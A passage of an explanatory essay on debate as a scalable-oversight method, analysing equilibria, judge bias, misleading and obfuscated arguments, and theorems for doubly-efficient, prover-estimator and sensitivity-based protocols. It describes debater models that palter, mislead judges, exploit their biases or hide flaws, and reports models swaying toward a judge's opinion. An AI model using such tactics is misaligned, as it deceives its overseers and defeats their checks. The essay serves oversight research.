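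The proof relies on t winning, not on t being true. So to show that the verdict is correct, we also need to show that truth has an advantage in the debate. Irving and colleagues claim a version of this, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and some later theorems prove that truth has an advantage for particular kinds of problem. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest defender of a true claim can always win, and an honest critic of a false claim can win with overwhelming probability. These guarantees hold for every question the protocol covers, not just on average.

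### Kovařík and Carey's model

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model debate in two phases. In the **answering phase**, both debaters see the question and the state of the world and give their answers at the same time. In the **argument phase**, they take turns making arguments. The judge can then run one experiment, such as checking a single fact, before scoring the debaters. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome.

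The value theorem makes this model much easier to analyze. Once the debaters have given answers a and b, the argument phase is a zero-sum game, so by the theorem it has a value, g(a, b). We can replace the argument phase with that number and treat the answering phase as a table with one value for each pair of answers.

Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters argue optimally after any pair of answers. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require this for pairs that never come up. The proof that both debaters choose t still works, because Alice can guarantee herself the value of any argument phase. If she switches to the true answer, she gets at least g(t, a), however Bob planned to argue.

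A debate is **truth-promoting**, in Kovařík and Carey's terms, if its outcome is always true in equilibrium. More generally, let τ be the distance between the outcome and the truth. A debate is ε-truth-promoting if

τ ≤ ε in every world, for every Nash equilibrium and every dialogue it can produce

This is a full guarantee, but only about outcomes, because τ depends on the winning answer and not on the arguments.

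To find out when debates are truth-promoting, Kovařík and Carey study a simple version called **feature debate**, which they based on Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the right answer is some function of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate m of the right answer. If Alice answered a and Bob answered b, Alice's payoff is

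|m − b| − |m − a|

She therefore wants her answer to be closer to the judge's estimate than Bob's is.

The main positive result is that N rounds are enough to get the right answer if it depends on at most N features. Suppose the question is whether three fire doors are all shut, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", and all three are shut. In a three-round debate, Alice can make sure that the judge learns about all three doors, whatever Bob does, so the judge's estimate is 1. If Alice answers 1 and Bob gives any other answer b, her payoff is |1 − b|, which is above 0. The true answer strictly beats every false one, so both debaters give it in every equilibrium.

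With only two rounds, every equilibrium can give the wrong answer. Suppose the judge initially thinks that each door is equally likely to be open or shut. The debater with the higher answer reveals two shut doors, and the other avoids the third door by talking about the carpet. The judge still thinks the third door has a 50% chance of being shut, so m = 0.5. An answer of 0.5 strictly beats every other answer, so both debaters give it in every equilibrium, even though both can see that all the doors are shut.

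Kovařík and Carey prove that the error can reach its maximum when a question depends on just one more feature than there are rounds. They also show that true but distracting evidence can use up the rounds. Bob might point out that an alarm went off near one of the doors last night, and Alice would have to use a turn to explain that it was a drill. As a practical check, they suggest measuring how much the payoffs change if the debaters argue in the opposite order. A large change means the last speaker can still move the judge's estimate a long way, so the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

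Debaters need so many rounds because they can reveal only one feature at a time. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, a single claim covers an enormous range of numbers, and the judge checks only one of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how many bits of a debate a judge needs to inspect. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the right answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

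Feature debate also rules out lying, since a debater can choose which features to reveal but can't misstate their values. Kovařík and Carey justify this by arguing that lying is a bad strategy if an opponent can point out a lie and the judge can then test and penalize it. But the payoff formula doesn't include a penalty for lying, and an opponent who is going to win anyway gains nothing by pointing out a lie. The theorem derives right answers from the assumption that statements are honest, so it is not evidence that debate would make them honest.

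### Biased judges

This assumes the judge starts with accurate beliefs. Kovařík and Carey suggest modeling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong beliefs and then updates on the evidence correctly. The debaters' payoffs still add up to zero, so the game still has a unique value, but a different answer may win.

Suppose the judge in the fire door debate wrongly thinks that each door has a 90% chance of being open. After two rounds, the judge knows that two doors are shut and gives the third only a 10% chance of being shut. Both debaters now answer 0.1 in every equilibrium, which is further from the truth than 0.5. With three rounds, the same bias does no harm, because a debater can reveal all three doors.

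Extra rounds may not help if the judge misreads the evidence itself. If a bias changes g(Canberra, Sydney) from 0.2 to −0.2, "Sydney" strictly beats "Canberra", so by the earlier proof both debaters say "Sydney" in every equilibrium. Having only one possible verdict is then a disadvantage, because training can't find an equilibrium with a better one. Human judges have biases that debaters could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

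One possible remedy is to change the rules so that Alice can't rely on the judge's mistakes. In a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Alice defends a claim and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. She therefore can't win with a false claim that depends on a few mistaken judgments, but she also loses when she defends a true claim that depends on a few judgments.

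It is also unclear which questions the fraction should refer to. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but the debaters could steer towards strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong.

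## What the rules leave open: misleading transcripts and dishonest off-path play

A debate's rules can leave room for misleading statements. Suppose a museum wants to know whether it sold more tickets in 2025 than in 2024, and the true answer is yes. The sales records run to thousands of pages. Alice and Bob have read them all, but the judge has time to check only one page.

Alice speaks first and has three options:

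- She can give the right answer with an honest argument, by saying "yes" and citing the two yearly totals.
- She can give the right answer with a misleading argument, by saying "yes" and citing the fact that sales doubled in May. This is true, but only because the museum closed for half of May 2024.
- She can give the wrong answer, "no".

If Alice says "yes", an honest Bob agrees, and he mentions the closure if she relied on May. A dishonest Bob insists that sales fell. If Alice says "no", an honest Bob refutes her by showing the judge the page with the yearly totals, and a dishonest Bob agrees with her.

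The judge upholds Alice's answer unless Bob produces a page that disproves it. No page disproves a right answer, so Bob can win only by refuting a wrong one. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

| Alice's opening | Bob replies honestly | Bob replies dishonestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, honest argument | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Right answer, misleading argument | Alice wins | Alice wins |
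| Wrong answer | Bob wins | Alice wins |

### Counting the equilibria

Alice has three strategies, one for each opening. Each of Bob's strategies must include a reply to every opening, so he has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. That makes 24 combinations, which game theorists call pure strategy profiles ("pure" means that nobody randomizes).

Alice gives the wrong answer in eight of these profiles, and none of the eight is an equilibrium. In four of them Bob agrees with her, but he could gain by refuting her. In the other four he refutes her, and she could gain by giving the right answer.

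In the remaining 16 profiles, Alice gives the right answer and wins. She can't do any better, and Bob loses whatever he says, so all 16 are equilibria. The next table lists them, with one row for each of Bob's strategies.

| Bob's reply to the honest argument | Bob's reply to the misleading argument | Bob's reply to the wrong answer | If Alice argues honestly | If Alice argues misleadingly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
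| honest | honest | honest | honest everywhere | misleading transcript |
| honest | dishonest | honest | honest transcript | misleading transcript |
| dishonest | honest | honest | misleading transcript | misleading transcript |
| dishonest | dishonest | honest | misleading transcript | misleading transcript |
| honest | honest | dishonest | honest transcript | misleading transcript |
| honest | dishonest | dishonest | honest transcript | misleading transcript |
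| dishonest | honest | dishonest | misleading transcript | misleading transcript |
| dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | misleading transcript | misleading transcript |

For the transcript to be honest, Alice has to argue honestly and Bob has to reply honestly to that argument. His replies to her other two possible openings can be anything, so 2 × 2 = 4 equilibria have an honest transcript. In only one of those four would Bob also reply honestly to both other openings.

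Subgame perfection requires Bob to refute the wrong answer, because he would win by doing so. Only the top four rows of the table meet this requirement, which leaves eight equilibria. Two of the eight have an honest transcript, and one is honest everywhere. Subgame perfection halves both the number of equilibria and the number with an honest transcript, so the share with an honest transcript stays at a quarter.

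These counts are not probabilities, since training might favor whichever argument is easier to learn, honest or misleading. The counts also depend on how many misleading arguments we include. If Alice has m of them, she has m + 1 ways to give the right answer and Bob has 2^(m+2) strategies, so there are (m + 1) × 2^(m+2) equilibria. A fraction 1/(2(m + 1)) of them have an honest transcript. With nine misleading arguments, one in 20 of the 20,480 equilibria has an honest transcript, and still only one equilibrium is honest everywhere.

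### Three freedoms

The equilibria differ from one another because the rules leave the players free in three ways.

Holland and colleagues showed that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a transcript conveys. The winner can choose among winning arguments. Suppose Alice would like the museum to keep paying for an advertising campaign that it ran in May 2025. If she cites the May figures, she wins the debate and also leaves the judge with a good opinion of the campaign. Another argument would win just as surely, so even a very slight preference for the campaign is enough to decide which one she uses. *Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem with research advice. A deceptive AI system could give sound advice about which experiments to run while consistently leaving out problems that the researchers had overlooked.

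A losing debater can choose among losing replies, as Bob did when he falsely disputed "ring" in the box game. With a less reliable judge, he might even prefer a false accusation. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that lowers their expected score but improves their chance of winning. A lie might do the same in a debate. They suggest letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, so that debaters would have a reason to avoid gambles that lower their average score. This would make no difference in the museum game unless the judge also marked Bob down for the false accusation, because all his replies to a right answer have the same average payoff.

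Finally, as in the box game, equilibrium doesn't constrain replies to moves that nobody makes, but those replies can still matter during training. If Bob would agree with "no", Alice loses nothing by drifting towards it, and for a while the museum would get wrong answers. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they never meet any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins until the other relearns.

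### Stricter kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists have long regarded the last of these freedoms as a defect of Nash equilibrium and have proposed many stricter definitions, called refinements, to deal with it. Subgame perfection, one of the earliest, rules out Bob's plan to agree with "no". It still allows both of his replies to "yes", because he loses either way, and both of Alice's winning arguments, because she can't do better than win.

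Subgame perfection therefore removes off-path dishonesty only where it would lower the player's payoff. Suppose Alice always argues honestly. Bob's reply to the misleading argument is then off the path, and it wouldn't affect who wins even if it were reached. So Bob can plan to reply with a lie, even in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Later refinements are stricter. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists nine that a computer can find efficiently in zero-sum games. Several assume that players occasionally make a move by accident. Every move then has a small chance of being played, so Bob needs a sensible reply to each one. In a proper equilibrium, players also make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones.

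None of this rules out any of the museum game's eight subgame-perfect equilibria. By the test in *Mistakes in Games* (2019), an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game survives trembles exactly when neither player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Agreeing with "no" is dominated, because refuting it is better whenever Alice says it. But neither of Alice's winning arguments dominates the other, and the same is true of Bob's two losing replies. Proper equilibrium doesn't separate them either, because it ranks moves only by payoff and their payoffs are equal.

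More generally, no refinement that depends only on payoffs can solve this problem, because the rows for Alice's two right answers in the payoff table are identical. If we swapped their labels, the game would be the same. So any such refinement that keeps an equilibrium in which Alice argues honestly must also keep the matching equilibrium in which she misleads. The same is true of Bob's honest and dishonest replies to a right answer.

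If one winning argument is riskier than another, a refinement can choose between them, but it may choose the misleading one. Ganzfried gives an example in which a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue to a second choice between 1 and 0. A player who never makes mistakes gets 1 either way. Under the kind of proper equilibrium that Ganzfried studies, the player must allow for a mistake at the second choice, and so takes the payoff immediately. Suppose Alice's honest argument takes two steps and her misleading argument takes one. If she might make a mistake at the second step, the same refinement would select the misleading argument.

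Changing the payoffs can do more. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to punish misleading behavior when the other debater exposes it. Bob would then have a reason to mention the closure in May 2024, and Alice would have a reason to cite the yearly totals instead. But Bob could still falsely accuse an honest Alice, because she has no later turn to expose him.

### Weakly and strongly solved games

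Researchers who solve board games by computer make a similar distinction. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) describes three standard levels of solution. An **ultra-weak solution** proves the result under perfect play but may not include a strategy for achieving it. A **weak solution** adds a strategy that guarantees this result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. A **strong solution** gives the result and the best play from every position that legal moves can reach.

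Othello, for example, is a draw under perfect play. *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a weak solution of the full 8 × 8 game. Takizawa points out that a strategy that guarantees a draw in a drawn game still counts as a weak solution if it misses a win after the opponent blunders. Bob is in much the same position if he would agree with the wrong answer, "no". He loses anyway when Alice plays perfectly, so his strategy does no worse than it has to, but he would miss a win if she ever gave that answer.

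The museum game's 16 equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that weakly solve the game, and its eight subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the pairs that strongly solve it.

Strong solutions take far more computation than weak ones, because a weak solution can ignore most of the positions that only bad play would reach. In an idealized game that lasts 20 moves, with ten options at each move, a program that searches in the best possible order can find a weak solution by examining roughly 10¹⁰ positions. Enumerating the whole game means examining about 10²⁰. Debates have vastly more possible moves than board games do, so checking a debater's reply to every possible statement is infeasible.

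Takizawa proposes an intermediate standard, the **semi-strong solution**, which covers every position that can arise when one player always makes the best move and the opponent does anything. In Connect Four, the rules allow 9,074 times as many positions as this solution covers. A developer who wants a debater to catch any false claim its opponent might make needs roughly this kind of guarantee, since it covers the opponent's mistakes but not the debater's own.

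Even a strong solution often leaves several equally good moves. Takizawa has to add a tie-breaking rule to choose one, and a fixed order of moves is enough. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris, Morabaraba, and Lasker Morris* (Gévay, 2014) discusses "ultra-strong" solutions, which choose moves that improve the chances of beating a fallible opponent. Choosing at random among good moves isn't enough, because the games might drag on for too long. The tie-breaking rule and the ultra-strong criterion both come from outside the rules of the game. Similarly, if a debater has several ways to win, honesty would have to be added as a criterion, because the goal of winning doesn't favor honest winning moves over dishonest ones.

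### What counts as dishonest

So far, "dishonest" has covered different kinds of behavior. Bob makes a false statement when he says that sales fell, but everything Alice says when she cites the May figures is true. Bob can win only if the judge rejects Alice's answer, so one could defend him as just playing the part the rules gave him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie has four parts: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Philosophers dispute each part, but the definition draws several distinctions that matter in a debate.

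A false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it. If Bob misread the records and thinks that sales fell, he is mistaken, not lying. By this definition, a true statement can also be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. A transcript can therefore show which statements are false, but not by itself which ones are lies.

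Alice's argument about May isn't a lie either. Philosophers call it a **palter**, an attempt to deceive someone with a true statement. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Leaving something out altogether doesn't count as a lie under this definition of lying, because the speaker has made no statement.

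The definition also requires the speaker to think of the listener as a person who can understand. The encyclopedia says that nobody can lie to something they believe to be a robot. Under this definition, a debater could not lie to a judge it knew was a language model. That would be a poor reason to call a debate honest, because the judge could still reach false conclusions and pass them on to people. For oversight, it makes more sense to ask whether the debater said something it believed to be false, or chose true statements to create a false impression. Both count as dishonest in the museum game.

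A more lenient definition would change the counts. The next table shows how many of the 16 equilibria pass under four definitions.

| Behavior that counts as dishonest | Honest transcript | Honest everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading arguments, attacks on a right answer, agreeing with a wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Attacks on a right answer, agreeing with a wrong answer | 8 | 2 |
| Misleading arguments, agreeing with a wrong answer | 8 | 4 |
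| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 16 | 8 |

In the last row, every transcript is honest, and the eight equilibria that are honest everywhere are exactly the subgame-perfect ones. So subgame perfection guarantees honesty in this game, but only if palters don't count as dishonest and Bob may say anything against a right answer.

### Defending an assigned side

The last of these allowances is the hardest to judge. Irving and colleagues emphasize that no one has to lie in the five-step game, but the PSPACE game and many experiments assign one debater a false answer.

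Lawyers face a similar question. *Boswell on Johnson on Lawyering* reproduces a conversation in which James Boswell asked Samuel Johnson whether pretending to hold a client's opinion damages a lawyer's honesty. Johnson answered that it was "properly no dissimulation", because everybody knows the lawyer is paid to do it.

This is a good defense of arguing the assigned side, but not of everything said in support of it. If the judge knows that the rules assign one debater to each answer, the judge will take "the answer is no" only as a statement of which side the speaker is on. But suppose Bob falsely claims that page 412 records 3,000 refunds. Knowing Bob's role gives the judge reason to be suspicious, but doesn't help the judge tell this false claim from a true one. Similarly, a lawyer in court may argue a weak case but may not lie to the judge about the facts.

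In some protocols, a change of wording is enough to keep the losing side honest. In the prime-counting game, the rules could have Bob say "show me the lower half" instead of calling Alice's count for that half wrong. This is a request, so it can't be false, and the game would proceed exactly as before. This doesn't work in a free-form debate, because the debaters have to make claims about the world to persuade the judge.

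A debater can also defend a false answer sincerely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that most debate experiments treat defending the wrong answer as lying, without checking what the debater believes. They asked four language models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, repeating and rephrasing each one. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model.

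All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever defended it. If the judge and the debaters tended to share opinions, debaters would win more often with their own beliefs even if they argued both sides equally well. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went *against* the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

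A debater that is free to choose its side might still argue for the one it expects to win with instead of the one it believes. In the experiment, when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model, the model often defended the judge's opinion instead of its own. It rarely did so without that description.

Boswell also worried that a lawyer might start wearing "the same mask in common life". Johnson thought that lawyers go back to their usual behavior as soon as they leave the court. Whether an AI system does the same after a debate has to be tested. This matters when a single model is trained to play both sides, as in Kenton and colleagues' work, because people who use the model afterwards need it to stop arguing against answers it rates as correct.

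## What the main debate theorems guarantee

In the museum game, every equilibrium led to the right verdict, but only one of the 16 was honest everywhere. Researchers have proved theorems about several more elaborate protocols, which differ in how much dishonesty they allow. A typical theorem establishes two properties. **Completeness** means that an honest defender of a true claim can win. **Soundness** means that an opponent can beat anyone who defends a false claim. Both properties guarantee that a good strategy exists, but to predict how debaters will behave, we also need to know which other strategies do just as well.

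### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE theorem from 2018 assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest debater. Its protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more computation than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less.

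Everyone first agrees on a procedure for answering the question, which may include steps that call for human judgment. The simplest version of the debate then has three stages.

1. Alice claims that the procedure gives the answer "yes", and writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

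If the procedure takes T steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The game therefore has a value of 1 or −1 on each question, and every Nash equilibrium gives the right verdict.

In this simple version, the rules force Alice to write only correct steps when the true answer is "yes", although the theorem itself doesn't guarantee that only honest strategies win. When the answer is "yes", Alice can win for certain, so in any equilibrium her strategy must win against every strategy Bob could use. If she wrote down even one wrong step, Bob could beat her by naming it.

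The same reasoning does not constrain what the loser does. When Alice has made no mistakes, Bob loses whichever step he accuses. When the true answer is "no", Bob wins if he plays well, whatever Alice writes, so she does no worse by writing nonsense.

Two extensions of the protocol also give the winner more freedom. In the first, Alice proposes and justifies the procedure herself. For example, when the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn, she could include only trials that lasted at least six weeks, or only those that lasted at least eight. If people would accept either rule, she can choose the one that makes her favorite studies look important.

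The second extension allows for human judgments that vary. At each step, Alice estimates how likely a person is to say "yes". For example, she might estimate that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then asks many people about that step. Alice wins if her estimate is close enough to the share who say "yes".

How accurate each of Alice's estimates has to be depends on a number K, which measures how much the final answer can shift when individual judgments shift slightly. If K is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, so Alice can misstate every estimate by a little less than 0.2 percentage points at little risk. This is the freedom to choose among winning arguments that Holland and colleagues describe.

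The number of human judgments in this version is constant, meaning it doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it can still be large. With K at 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, more than anyone could collect for each debate. The proof isn't optimized to keep the constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer.

### Obfuscated arguments

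Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this can be infeasible even when an AI system has a short way to reach the answer, because an argument that people can follow may be far longer.

One remedy is to explore only part of the argument, as in the prime-counting game, but this requires Bob to know which part contains the mistake. He can find it in that game because he has unlimited computing power.

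Suppose instead that Alice claims a particular 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and neither debater has a practical way to find them.

Alice splits the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then splits the range he picked into ten again. Getting down to a single number takes about 308 rounds. Bob almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor, so the judge finds nothing wrong and Alice wins.

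This is an **obfuscated argument**. Both debaters know that it contains a mistake, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano use a similar example about factoring in *Debate update*, and say that it probably wouldn't defeat a real debate. An honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so Bob's failure to find a factor proves little.

They were more worried about their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. To build one, the debater keeps adding claims that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, but that have only about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has probably made several false claims without knowing which ones they are.

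The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which the critic can't find a mistake, because many honest arguments also fit that description. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument needs 60 claims to be true and each has an independent 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 55% chance of being sound.

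### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to judge how likely each one is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob's task to code review, where a reviewer may not be able to find a bug but can often tell which parts of the code are likely to have one.

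1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. A computer draws "yes" or "no" at random using Bob's probability. If the result matches Alice's answer, she gets a small reward.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. The computer draws one combination and works out what it implies for the original claim.
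5. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stakes for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 to 5 with higher stakes. After the last split, a human judges a single claim, and that judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum.

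The protocol works for arguments that are **stable**, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Lower values of ρ are better. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance of error overall. If the conclusion instead needs support from a majority of 90 research papers, and 60 of them support it, ρ is only 4, because errors in a few papers don't change the majority.

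This definition is the main correction in the July 2026 version of the paper. The earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The new definition uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

Stability also determines how quickly the stakes rise. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has three rounds of splitting. Alice correctly answers "yes", but Bob says "yes" has only a 50% chance of being right. The initial reward is 1/256, so Bob saves half of that, about 0.002, by understating the probability.

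Bob's error then leads to a loss. If his probabilities for the subclaims are accurate, they contradict his first estimate, and he loses the difference to Alice. To stay consistent, he must be wrong about at least one subclaim by at least a quarter of his original error. Alice picks that subclaim, and the stakes quadruple. The table shows how much Bob loses if he stays consistent for as long as possible and then gives accurate probabilities.

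| When Bob's figures become accurate | Stakes | Smallest error he can have by then | Cost to Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First split | 1/64 | 0.5 | 0.0078 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 0.125 | 0.0078 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 0.031 | 0.0078 |
| Human judgment | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |

Delaying doesn't help Alice's opponent, because each round divides the error by at most four and multiplies the stakes by four. He always gives up at least 0.0078 to save 0.002. An honest Alice can therefore guarantee herself an average gain of at least 1/256 per debate, if she knows the truth about every subclaim.

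### How accurate the answers are

The main theorem about equilibrium play uses Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as the leader who commits first. In an **α-approximate** equilibrium, neither player could gain more than α by doing something else. Let d be the number of rounds of splitting. The theorem says that in every such equilibrium,

P(Alice's answer is right) > 1 − 5ε, provided that α < ε/ρ^(d+1)

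With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But this requires α to be less than 0.01/256, or about 0.00004. Alice's whole reward for honest play is 1/256, so neither player can fall short of their best possible play by even 1% of that reward.

The theorem also requires the splits to be stable and Alice to be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

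The theorem's guarantee about answers holds in every equilibrium of this kind, but it covers only average accuracy across questions. If 4% of the questions are about chemistry, the theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which Alice gets all of them wrong.

It also does little to constrain what Alice says after she has given the right answer. If Bob correctly says that a true claim is certain, and his probabilities for the subclaims agree with that, the difference in step 5 is zero. Alice then loses nothing by accusing him of overestimating, even though she knows the accusation is false.

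If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, Alice may lose despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

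### What the estimator has to say

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to show that Bob can handle obfuscated arguments. They do this by giving him probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones.

In the example with ten ranges, one range contains a factor, but Alice doesn't know which. Bob can say that exactly one of her ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each of Bob's probabilities is wrong in a sense, since nine of the claims are certainly true and one is certainly false, but Alice can't exploit this. If she says that 90% is too low for a particular range, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average.

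Formally, for any test that a small program could run with Alice's help, the average result on true answers must differ by less than some small number δ from the average result on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. If Bob meets this requirement, Alice can't reliably earn anything by challenging him. Almost all her reward then has to come from the first step, where Bob's probabilities limit it to about 1/256 times the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

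A debater who doesn't know where the factor is can honestly say "10% each", but the proof doesn't depend on what Bob knows. If Bob has found the factor and conceals it by still giving each range 10%, Alice can't tell the difference, so the limit on her reward is the same. The verdict is therefore secure whether or not Bob reports what he knows.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy. Its procedure starts with uniform probabilities, finds a test that distinguishes them from the truth, adjusts them to pass that test, and repeats until no such test is left. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody can feasibly compute. The proof shows only that the finished strategy would be fairly small.

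Even then, Bob's strategy is guaranteed to be "fairly small" only if each split has few subclaims. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With 90 research papers, this factor is about 10⁸¹. A cleverer strategy could use the fact that the papers all count equally, but the general proof does not.

For actual training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a near-best response. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this training will reach an equilibrium, and Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) report that their agents settled into degenerate strategies instead.

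### A limit on sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works for the same stable arguments. They showed that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, and this gives Bob an easy rule for deciding what to check.

1. Alice states her answer.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. Under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, the labels must imply her answer, or she loses.
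3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the labels. If the sensitivity is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat for that subclaim.
5. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her label for it is right.

Suppose Alice says that most of 90 papers support a claim, and labels 60 of them as supportive. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 45 papers support the claim, so at least 15 of the 60 labels are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which labels are false, he can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a 15/60, or 1/4, chance of picking a false one.

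For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims whose labels would change the conclusion if they were all false must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. In the example, Bob gives 1/15 to each of the 60 papers, for a total of 4. He picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, so whenever Alice's conclusion is wrong, his chance of picking a false label is at least 1/ρ.

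By contrast, suppose Alice labels only 50 of 99 papers as supportive. A single false label could change the conclusion, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The sensitivity is 50, so if the limit is 4, Alice loses immediately.

A false label becomes the claim that Alice has to defend in the next round, and the argument repeats. Whatever strategy she uses, the chance that a wrong answer loses is therefore at least

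1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is only 1/64, so Alice could get away with a wrong answer in most single debates. To catch her at least 95% of the time, Bob needs 191 independent runs. If each of the three rounds splits a claim into 90, the tree has 729,000 claims at the bottom, far more than the number of runs Bob needs.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can ask for human judgments but can't inspect how people make them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least 4, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 judgments to be right 95% of the time.

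The protocol also tolerates larger departures from optimal play than prover-estimator debate does. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, Alice can score 1 on every question by playing honestly. If she instead answers 5% of questions incorrectly, Bob can lower her average score by at least 0.05 × 2/64, or about 0.0016. A 5% error rate is therefore ruled out if each player is within about 0.0008 of optimal play, which is 20 times the earlier limit of 0.00004. If each question is run 191 times and Alice has to win every run, the limit rises to about 0.05.

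### Does dominance make the debaters honest?

Li and colleagues call honest and correct play a dominant strategy for both debaters. It is only weakly dominant for Alice, because some dishonest strategies can do equally well.

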